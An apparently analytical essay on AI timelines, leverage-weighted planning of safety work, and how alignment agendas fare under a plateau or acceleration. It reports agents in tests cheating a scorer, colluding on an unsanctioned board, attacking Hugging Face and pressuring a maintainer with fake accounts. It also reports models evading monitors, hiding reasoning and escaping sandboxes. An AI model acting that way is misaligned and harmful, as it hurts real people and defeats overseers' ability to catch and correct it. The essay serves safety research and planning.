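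Most of the methods give a date in 2027. Extending the recent trend in research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Using staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because nearly all the methods draw on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic.

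Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has moved in the same direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

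A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
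|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
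| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |

Automating AI research is a much narrower milestone than outperforming strong professionals in every office job, so it could happen in 2027 even if the panel is right about 2050. AI companies have more data, expertise and incentive to automate their own research than to automate most other occupations, and a single difficult job would be enough to delay the panel's milestone.

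The difference in definitions explains only part of the gap. Surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding as the panel's milestone, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a substantial chance of happening before 2028. The panel answered half a year before METR's assessment, and some panel members may have changed their minds since. The larger disagreement seems to be about what happens once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect that research to give AI broad expertise within months. The panel's median dates make sense if the feedback between AI research and better AI weakens, or if AI must learn many jobs slowly from experience that AI research can't replace.

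## Forethought's estimate of when safety effort counts most

People who work on AI safety have to choose projects now, although forecasters disagree by about twenty years over when AI will outperform skilled professionals in every field. One way to choose is to weight each possible date by its probability and by leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that date is right. Even an unlikely plateau or acceleration can then deserve effort, because a scenario with a 10% chance and a leverage of 5 has the same weight as one with a 50% chance and a leverage of 1.

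Many more people have estimated the probabilities than the leverage. The most detailed attempt to estimate leverage is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Taylor and MacAskill think that some kinds of safety work, but not others, do the most good if powerful AI arrives soon. People often make this claim about safety work in general, arguing that the danger is greater in that case and fewer others will have had time to work on it.

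### An example with invented numbers

The rule multiplies three numbers for each scenario and adds up the results:

value of a project = sum of (probability × leverage × effect)

In this table, leverage is how much ordinary safety work achieves in that scenario, and effect is how much a particular project achieves there compared with ordinary work. All the numbers are invented.

| | AI research automated early | Automated later | Automated much later |
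|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Leverage | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Effect of a quick project | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effect of a slow project | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The quick project scores 0.60 + 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.77, and the slow one 0 + 0.53 + 0.30 = 0.83. The slow project is slightly better, even though it achieves nothing in the most likely and highest-leverage scenario. If the probabilities change to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the quick project scores 1.02 and the slow one 0.56.

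The two projects tie when the chance of early automation is about 42%, assuming the other two scenarios keep their relative odds. They also tie at the original probabilities if leverage in the early scenario is 1.64 instead of 1.5. Nobody can estimate leverage that precisely, so the rule is most useful when one project wins by a wide margin.

### Three dates for automated AI research

Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On the 2027 path, one of today's leading American companies very likely does so first, mainly through better software. AI then improves very fast, and governments have had little time to prepare. On the 2035 path, the leader could be Chinese, a newcomer or a government project, and AI at today's level has had years to spread through the economy. On the 2045 path, China and the United States are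 about equally likely to lead.

On the 2027 path, AI progress continues to accelerate. The 2035 path could involve slow growth or a short stall, since Forethought allows for a brief AI winter after today's paradigm reaches its limits. The 2045 path could involve a longer stall before a new paradigm. The note doesn't cover a near plateau that lasts beyond 2045. Work to prevent an AI takeover would probably have little leverage in that case.

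For each path, the note splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value = P × V

P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. V is how good the future is if there is no takeover, on a scale where a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. Work that raises P by ΔP gains ΔP × V, which is called takeover impact in the note. Work that raises V by ΔV, for example by making a coup harder, gains P × ΔV, which is called trajectory impact.

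Preventing a takeover is worth more if the world does well afterwards, so V matters as well as ΔP. Arguments about leverage usually include only ΔP, but V may also differ between the three dates.

A later date probably means AI improves more slowly once research is automated. Feedback through software works faster than feedback through chip design or production, and developers will probably automate the software side first. Progress may also arrive late because each improvement is hard to find, which would also slow the later stages. Institutions would then have more warning and more time to use AI's help.

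On the other hand, a later date gives China more time to take the lead, which Taylor and MacAskill think would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. A later date also allows more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could strike before more advanced AI helps to prevent them.

### What makes 2035 look better than 2027

In the appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of clearing four hurdles, assuming no AI takeover. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good-enough values" are values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. The last hurdle covers people who fix their values too early or adopt harmful ideas, and groups that fail to strike bargains with one another.

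| Chance of clearing each hurdle | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Good-enough values have influence | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
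| Value of the future (product) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 31% more on the 2035 path than on the 2027 path, and by MacAskill's it is worth 56% more. Forethought gives this range as 30–50%. Compared with the 2045 path, the future on the 2035 path is worth 75% more by Taylor's figures and 62% more by MacAskill's. The note gives 93% for Taylor because it prints the 2045 product as 0.14, but Taylor's four figures for that path multiply to 0.157.

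According to the note, the main drawback of the 2027 path is a greater risk of extreme power concentration. But the row for that risk favours 2035 by a factor of only 1.05 for Taylor and 1.08 for MacAskill. The values row favours 2035 more, by 1.14 and 1.22, as does the reflection row, by 1.10 and 1.21. If those two rows were the same for both dates, 2035 would be only 4–6% better. Power concentration does partly influence the values row, since both researchers worry about outcomes in which, say, 100 people hold most of the power.

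The values and reflection rows are also very uncertain. Taylor calls the figures guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. Raising Taylor's 2027 figures in those two rows by eight points each would put 2027 slightly ahead of 2035. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest on another day. They think the idea of including V matters more than their numbers, which seems right.

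In Taylor's row on power concentration, the rising risk from Chinese dominance nearly cancels out the falling risk of an American coup. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead over everyone else at 10%, 30% and 50% on the three dates, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The chance that the United States gains one is 85%, 55% and 35%, with a coup risk of 22%, 10% and 7% if it does. An American coup therefore accounts for about 19 of the 24 points of risk on the 2027 path, and China for about 15 of the 20 points on the 2035 path. Halving the assumed risk under Chinese dominance would slightly increase 2035's advantage over 2027 without changing the order of the three dates.

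Taylor and MacAskill also disagree about why 2045 is worse than 2035, so their agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Taylor's estimate falls mainly because of the reflection row, and MacAskill's mainly because of the values row.

The result depends even more on the assumption that almost all the value lies in near-best futures. Someone who thinks most futures without a takeover or another catastrophe are about equally good would use only the catastrophe row, where 2027 comes out about 1% better than 2035.

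### Direct work, funding and the longer-term future

On these estimates, preventing takeover has more leverage on the 2027 path only if the same effort reduces the risk by at least 30–50% more there than on the 2035 path. If that effort would cut the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 path, it would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 path to have the same leverage.

Forethought considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, with so little time to found organisations or train people. With more time, funders could build up projects gradually. They might also be able to pay for human-level AI workers, which don't need to be recruited and are available in any number.

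The safety community's resources could also grow a good deal by then. The effective altruism movement, which provides much of the field's funding, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other funders would also have time to respond, so more people would be working on whatever risk remained, and there would be less of it.

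For people who want to improve the future beyond preventing takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for about 2045. They expect P to be higher on later dates, but can't tell whether ΔV would be larger or smaller. This seems to be their weakest recommendation, because a higher P makes little difference unless the risk of takeover is large. If P rose from 80% to 90%, the same improvement in V would be worth only 12.5% more. Safety researchers also have close ties to today's leading companies, and could lose the influence those ties give them if governments or Chinese developers take the lead. That loss might easily outweigh the 12.5% gain.

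A new paradigm could also make P lower on later dates. Today's models learn about human values from human text, which may make them easier to align than, for example, systems trained from scratch to win games. Forethought still thinks takeover is less likely on later dates overall.

For work against takeover, the main question is how much more risk a given effort can remove if AI arrives early, which the note doesn't estimate. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), an essay published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, suggests leverage weights of 3 for work before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 after that. Dividing the 3 by Taylor's and MacAskill's advantage for 2035 still leaves early work with a leverage of about 2, so including V would not change the conclusion for anyone who accepts those weights. But tlevin adapted them from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question,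 and says they could be totally wrong.

The essay applies the weights to the choice between taking a policy job now and first doing a two-year master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. tlevin starts from rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of when the most important decisions about AI will happen:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
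|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With leverage, starting at once scores about 87 and the degree about 61. Starting at once scores higher if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, so someone can agree with tlevin about the degree without accepting a weight as high as 3.

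### Why optimists and pessimists plan for different dates

Leverage also depends on how dangerous each timeline is. Delaney describes two opposite arguments in *What timelines to act on*. People who think the overall risk is low should expect most of the danger to be on unusually short timelines, so they should act as if AI will arrive soon. People who think the risk is very high may see little hope on short timelines, so they should prepare for longer ones, where success is still possible.

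Both arguments follow from a model in which the chance of success, P, is a logistic function of effort. A small amount of extra effort raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. In an invented example, an optimist puts P at 70% for an early date and 95% for a late one. The products are 0.21 and 0.05, so extra effort raises P over four times as much for the early date. A pessimist who puts P at 5% and 40% gets 0.05 and 0.24, so extra effort raises P five times as much for the late date. These differences are larger than any in the appendix to Forethought's note, and they come from views about takeover risk, not about when AI will arrive.

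Delaney also points out that early arrival is easier to plan for, since people know which companies and politicians will probably be involved. But many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some kinds of work, possibly including certain international agreements, also require steps that must happen one after another. On balance, Delaney favours planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That is earlier than the median but usually not the earliest date that seems possible.

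### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from now.

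Even people known for short timelines can give a wide range of dates. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027 and leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

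Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments hedge too little. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. People who already work on AI safety may have the opposite problem of betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it.

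Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from planning to real influence. In March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. Projects that build on themselves can more than make up for such a loss. One example is Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities and which now has more than 10,000 members. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

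His advice applies mainly to the combined work of everyone preparing for the transition to advanced AI. As a group, they should prepare both for AI next year and for AI in the 2040s, but each person can specialise. Delaney similarly suggests that staff at leading AI companies concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Specialists can also make better use of their skills and contacts than people who divide their time among several scenarios.

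Naming a year can also do damage if that year passes quietly. Ord expects some people to treat AI 2027 as a failed prediction if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, although its authors meant it to illustrate what could happen. Progress has been both slower and faster than the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

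Predicting a date that turns out to be too early would do damage in the slower scenarios, when safety researchers would need public support for years longer. Suppose the quick project in the invented example is a campaign built around the prediction that AI will arrive in 2027, and its effect in both later scenarios is −0.5 because people stop listening. At the original probabilities, its score falls from 0.77 to 0.35, well below the slow project's 0.83. A campaign that said AI might arrive in 2027 but could take much longer would probably avoid most of this loss.

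### Can work for later dates wait?

One argument for starting with work that assumes short timelines is that work for longer timelines can wait. If AI arrives soon, only work people do now will help, but if it doesn't, they will have time to change their plans. Delaney calls this option value and notes that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse.

Forethought agrees in part, since research aimed at an early date also trains people who can work on other problems later. But delay would harm some work that takes years to produce results. A student who becomes interested in AI safety today may lead a research group in 2035, and someone who wins a state office now may hold a national one by then. A strong AI safety community in China would also take years to build. By contrast, detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI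 arrives soon. The argument for waiting is therefore good for work that a larger group could finish quickly later, but weak for work that needs many years however many people join.

A slow project may also have some value if AI arrives early. The 2025 post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could take over unfinished alignment research, so people would have to rely less on AI's judgment about what to study. The slow project's effect in the early scenario above would then be greater than zero. At the second set of probabilities, though, it would have to be about 0.5, half that of the quick project, for the two to tie. An unfinished research plan may not be worth that much, especially if AI could have written a similar one itself.

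### How the evidence of November 2026 changes the weights

METR's latest time horizons and its assessment of Anthropic make early arrival more likely. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 because of METR's assessment. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

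The table uses the decision rule to show how many times as effective a slow project must be, if it is finished in time, to match a quick one. This multiple is 1 + L × q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that AI arrives before the slow project is finished and L is the leverage of early work relative to later work. The quick project is assumed to be equally effective whenever AI arrives.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Equal leverage | Early leverage 1.5 times as high | Early leverage 3 times as high |
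|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

Ord's estimate for a five-year project corresponds to the first row. The 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give for expert-level AI before 2028 puts the same project in the second row or lower. Even in the bottom row, an exceptional slow project can be the better choice, since Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. But anyone who accepts the November forecasts would now find it hard to justify a slow project that is only slightly better than a quick one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates, so its members would have much less reason to change their plans.

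The same evidence barely changes estimates of leverage, because each estimate already assumes a particular date for the automation of AI research. If AI research is automated in 2027, the number of trained safety researchers, their influence at AI companies and the readiness of governments won't depend on how likely anyone thought that was in advance. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models, not how much good an extra researcher or million dollars would do. Its figures therefore shouldn't change the mind of anyone who disagreed with Taylor and MacAskill about leverage in January.

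However, less than thirteen months now remain until the end of 2027, down from almost two years when the note came out. An eighteen-month research programme could have finished in time for the 2027 path if it had started in January 2026. If it starts now, it can help only on the later paths.

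## Alignment research under a plateau and under acceleration

If AI stopped improving today, developers would still have to align the systems they have already built. In July 2026, existing models attacked real organisations and people during tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. Researchers would have more time to deal with such behaviour under a plateau than under continued acceleration. Some research is better suited to one case than the other, and some would lose much of its value if a different kind of AI replaced today's systems.

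### The incidents of July 2026

The larger incident began in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, where each agent had its own closed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

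AISI's incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

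Such behaviour seems rare outside tests of this kind. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access. It found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

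The models apparently believed that nothing was real, but this only partly excuses their behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

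A plateau in ability could even make such incidents more common, because AI would keep getting cheaper. The cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year at Genewein and colleagues' rates. If use grew fourfold a year in response, AI would do 64 times as many tasks after three years. The rate of harmful actions per task would have to fall by more than 98% to keep the total number of harmful actions constant.

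### Fast and slow research

We can judge a research agenda by how long it takes to produce results and whether it depends on today's paradigm. Slow agendas lose the most if progress keeps accelerating, because powerful AI may arrive before they produce anything. Agendas that depend on language models lose the most if progress stalls and a new paradigm follows. A near plateau suits both kinds of agenda, because researchers have time and the systems stay much the same. Slow growth suits them almost as well, but their methods must keep working as models improve. Leverage then determines how much success in each scenario should count.

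### Training models to behave well

Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developers intend, usually through examples of good conduct and rewards for good answers. It produces results within months, but it may fail in situations that the training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

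In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some kinds of training carry over further than others.

Under a near plateau, narrow training would be a nuisance that developers could work around by correcting failures one at a time. Each correction would stay useful because the next model would be much like the last. Under slow growth, developers would have to repeat part of this work for each new generation of models. Under continued acceleration, models would keep encountering situations that nobody had trained them for, so poor generalisation would matter most.

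More RL could make alignment training harder even without a new paradigm, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Pretraining makes a model imitate human text, in which people who act kindly are usually not plotting anything. RL on checkable tasks instead reinforces whatever behavior succeeds, including lying and cheating if the checks allow it. It makes models more competent but also increases the risk of scheming, a tradeoff Byrnes describes as an exchange rate. Developers can improve the rate by fixing faulty checks, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they can eliminate the added risk.

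When AISI replayed its July test, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better training or better recognition of tests.

### Reading a model's visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity. This monitoring works today, needs no theory of how the model computes its answers, and can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. But it helps only while models need to write down their important reasoning and do so honestly.

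Both conditions are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are declining, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

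If written reasoning becomes uninformative, a monitor has to rely on the model's actions. AISI tested this by instructing models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its test runs, and if it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI used a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

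Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The high refusal rate and the more successful escapes fit that description. A near plateau would probably stop most of the decline in monitorability, since models would no longer get better at reasoning without writing it down. Companies would still have an incentive to shorten visible reasoning to save money, though. Under slow growth, monitoring that reasoning would gradually become less useful. Under continued acceleration, it may be very useful for a year or two and then fail when people need it most.

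Developers can keep chain-of-thought monitoring useful for longer, and Korbak and colleagues recommend that they consider how their design decisions affect it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, adds that the systems that record and display a model's actions need strong security, since a misbehaving agent could tamper with them. The recent incidents left plenty of evidence, so current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. Secure records would be useful in every scenario, even under a new paradigm, because they don't depend on a system reasoning in words.

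### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a neural network to find out how it produces its behaviour. If they succeed, they could detect a harmful plan that a model never writes down. That would make interpretability the natural substitute for visible reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

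Interpretability would probably gain more from a near plateau than any other agenda. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and September 2026, so a six-month study of the first would have ended after two newer models had replaced it. Some findings carry over to the next model, but researchers have to check which ones. In a plateau, a team could study nearly the same model for years. Slow growth would give the team more time between models, while continued acceleration would leave human researchers further behind unless AI did much of the work.

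Under a new paradigm, some of the tools would probably still work, but most of the findings would probably no longer apply. Researchers should be able to record a network's activity, and change parts of it to see what happens, in almost any neural network. But a detailed account of how a language model represents deception, for example, might be of little use for a system that learned in another way. This prediction is based on how the methods work, since there is no new paradigm to test it on.

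### Testing models before and after release

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, while alignment evaluations measure whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. Evaluations are useful immediately, because developers can delay a release or add safeguards when a model fails. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years.

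A good test result is harder to interpret than a bad one. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. It recommends relying more on gradual release and continuous monitoring.

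Under a near plateau, testers could keep examining the same models, and a result would stay valid for as long as people used them. Acceleration makes results go out of date sooner and makes each new model more dangerous to misjudge. Evaluations are valuable in both cases, but for different reasons, and they also help people tell which case they are in.

If a future system keeps learning while people use it, a test before release would reveal less. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Testers would then have to repeat their evaluations for as long as the system is in use. Secure test environments would still be valuable, and Byrnes wants researchers to develop them before the new paradigm looks important.

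### A stall followed by a sudden rise

Two detailed forecasts from 2025 describe a stall followed by a new paradigm. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis expected language models to become useful tools but never autonomous innovators. He predicted that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within a year of that. Byrnes also expects language models to fall short of human level, and guesses that a different kind of AI will reach it in 5 to 25 years.

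Ruthenis's forecast now looks too pessimistic about mathematics. He doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and said the rest of his predictions might be invalid if it did. Dwarkesh Patel has since described AI's effect on the field as an avalanche. Ruthenis was more accurate about work that is hard to check, where he expected RL to bring little improvement. METR and Epoch AI still find that models show poor judgment on such work, though it is improving in some respects. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than he expected.

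Byrnes bases the case for a sudden rise on the human brain. Its learning algorithm is simple enough for our genes to encode, yet it let people invent farming, science and computers without any redesign. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. Once researchers find it, they may need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to turn a seemingly irrelevant system into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. A team of 30 could do that in a year, and Byrnes estimates that the whole step would take zero to two years.

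In this account, the rise is sudden because the new method needs very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. The large data centres built for language models are a separate concern because they could immediately run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system.

Scott Alexander's argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) relies more directly on the accumulated compute. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to build up the necessary scale. The data centres for a new method would already exist, so if it could use as much compute as today's models, it might skip the years of growth that language models needed.

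A long stall could shrink the supply of compute if investors lost interest, but even a severe collapse in spending could leave plenty for a new method. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled in a year, that annual spending on new ones then falls by 90% and stays there, and that chips last six years. If a dollar still bought 49% more computing power each year, the stock after six years would be about twice as large as when the stall began, even though all the original chips would be gone. Chips would probably improve more slowly than that, however, since sales pay for chip research.

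Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the next major discovery might take. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of a discovery of similar size within three years and a median wait of nine. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which he dates from 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years and a median wait of about sixteen. He thinks these estimates are probably too long, because there are now many more researchers and AI will help them. If language models stopped improving, he expects companies would try the ideas they already have and resume progress after a few months.

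That expectation seems too confident. By the same formula, the chance of waiting more than ten years for something as important as the transformer is 9/19, or 47%. Having many untested ideas doesn't guarantee that one of them works, and no replacement for the fastest jet engines ever set the official speed record. Still, Alexander shows that needing a new paradigm is not by itself a reason to expect decades of safety.

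Critics of Byrnes also doubt that the next rise would be so abrupt. Today's language models, too, have a core simple enough to explain in a short guide, yet making them this capable took years of work. Developers could also combine a new method with language models or train it partly on human examples, which might make its abilities grow more gradually. If these critics are wrong, researchers would have almost no time to adapt once the new paradigm became visible, so they would have to prepare during the stall.

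### How much would carry over

Byrnes expects today's alignment methods to carry over poorly because language models get most of their abilities by imitating people. In a made-up example, a model has a 10^−50 chance of writing a difficult proof before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Later training mostly selects among behaviours the model already learned from people.

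A brain-like AI would not learn by this kind of imitation. It would observe what people do without coming to want to act the same way. Its goals would come from a reward function, the program that scores its actions during learning, and nobody knows how to write one that reliably makes an AI care about people. The *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of Byrnes's revised series for newcomers, therefore treats the design of reward functions as central to the problem.

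The table compares what each method needs with what such a system would probably provide.

| Method | What it needs | Would brain-like AI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training as done today | Good behaviour learned from human text | No |
| Reading visible reasoning | Important reasoning in readable words | Probably not |
| Interpretability | A network whose activity researchers can record | Probably, but organised differently |
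| Evaluations before release | Abilities that change little afterwards | No, if it keeps learning |
| Theory of agents | A system that pursues goals | Yes |

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes the argument further. It accepts that language models show no sign of a hidden planner that quietly seeks power, but treats this as evidence that they are not yet the kind of AI that classic alignment theory describes, rather than as evidence against the theory. The position is consistent, but it makes good behaviour by today's models almost irrelevant as evidence. Anyone who holds it should say in advance what a future system would have to do to count against the theory.

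The opposing view is that today's systems are imperfect evidence but the best available, because nobody has built another kind of general-purpose AI to test. Theorists had long worried that AI would cheat on tests or reason its way around instructions, and researchers can now measure how often models do so and which training reduces it. Byrnes himself accepts that Claude's generally good behaviour is some evidence about current language models.

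A new paradigm may also share more with the present one than Byrnes expects. Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, even if it is not a language model. If he is right, methods that depend only on neural networks or deep learning would still work, though methods that depend on human text might not. People would also keep some practical knowledge, such as how to isolate a test, preserve records and investigate an incident.

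A near plateau, slow growth and continued acceleration could all involve systems close to today's, which favours the opposing view for most present work. But it does not justify putting all effort into such systems. If progress stalls, much of the most refined work on language models could lose its value within a couple of years, leaving no time to start on the alternatives.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

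Developers could also use AI to do alignment research, which would matter most if progress accelerated beyond what human researchers could follow. The danger is that AI speeds up capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a January 2026 forecast, rated ten research areas on how soon AI could make work in them ten times faster. Each area's overall score out of ten combines seven factors, based on the author's own judgments and ratings from three AI models. The table gives two of the factors and the overall score for seven of the areas.

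| Area | Clear feedback | Not limited by compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people supervise AI) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
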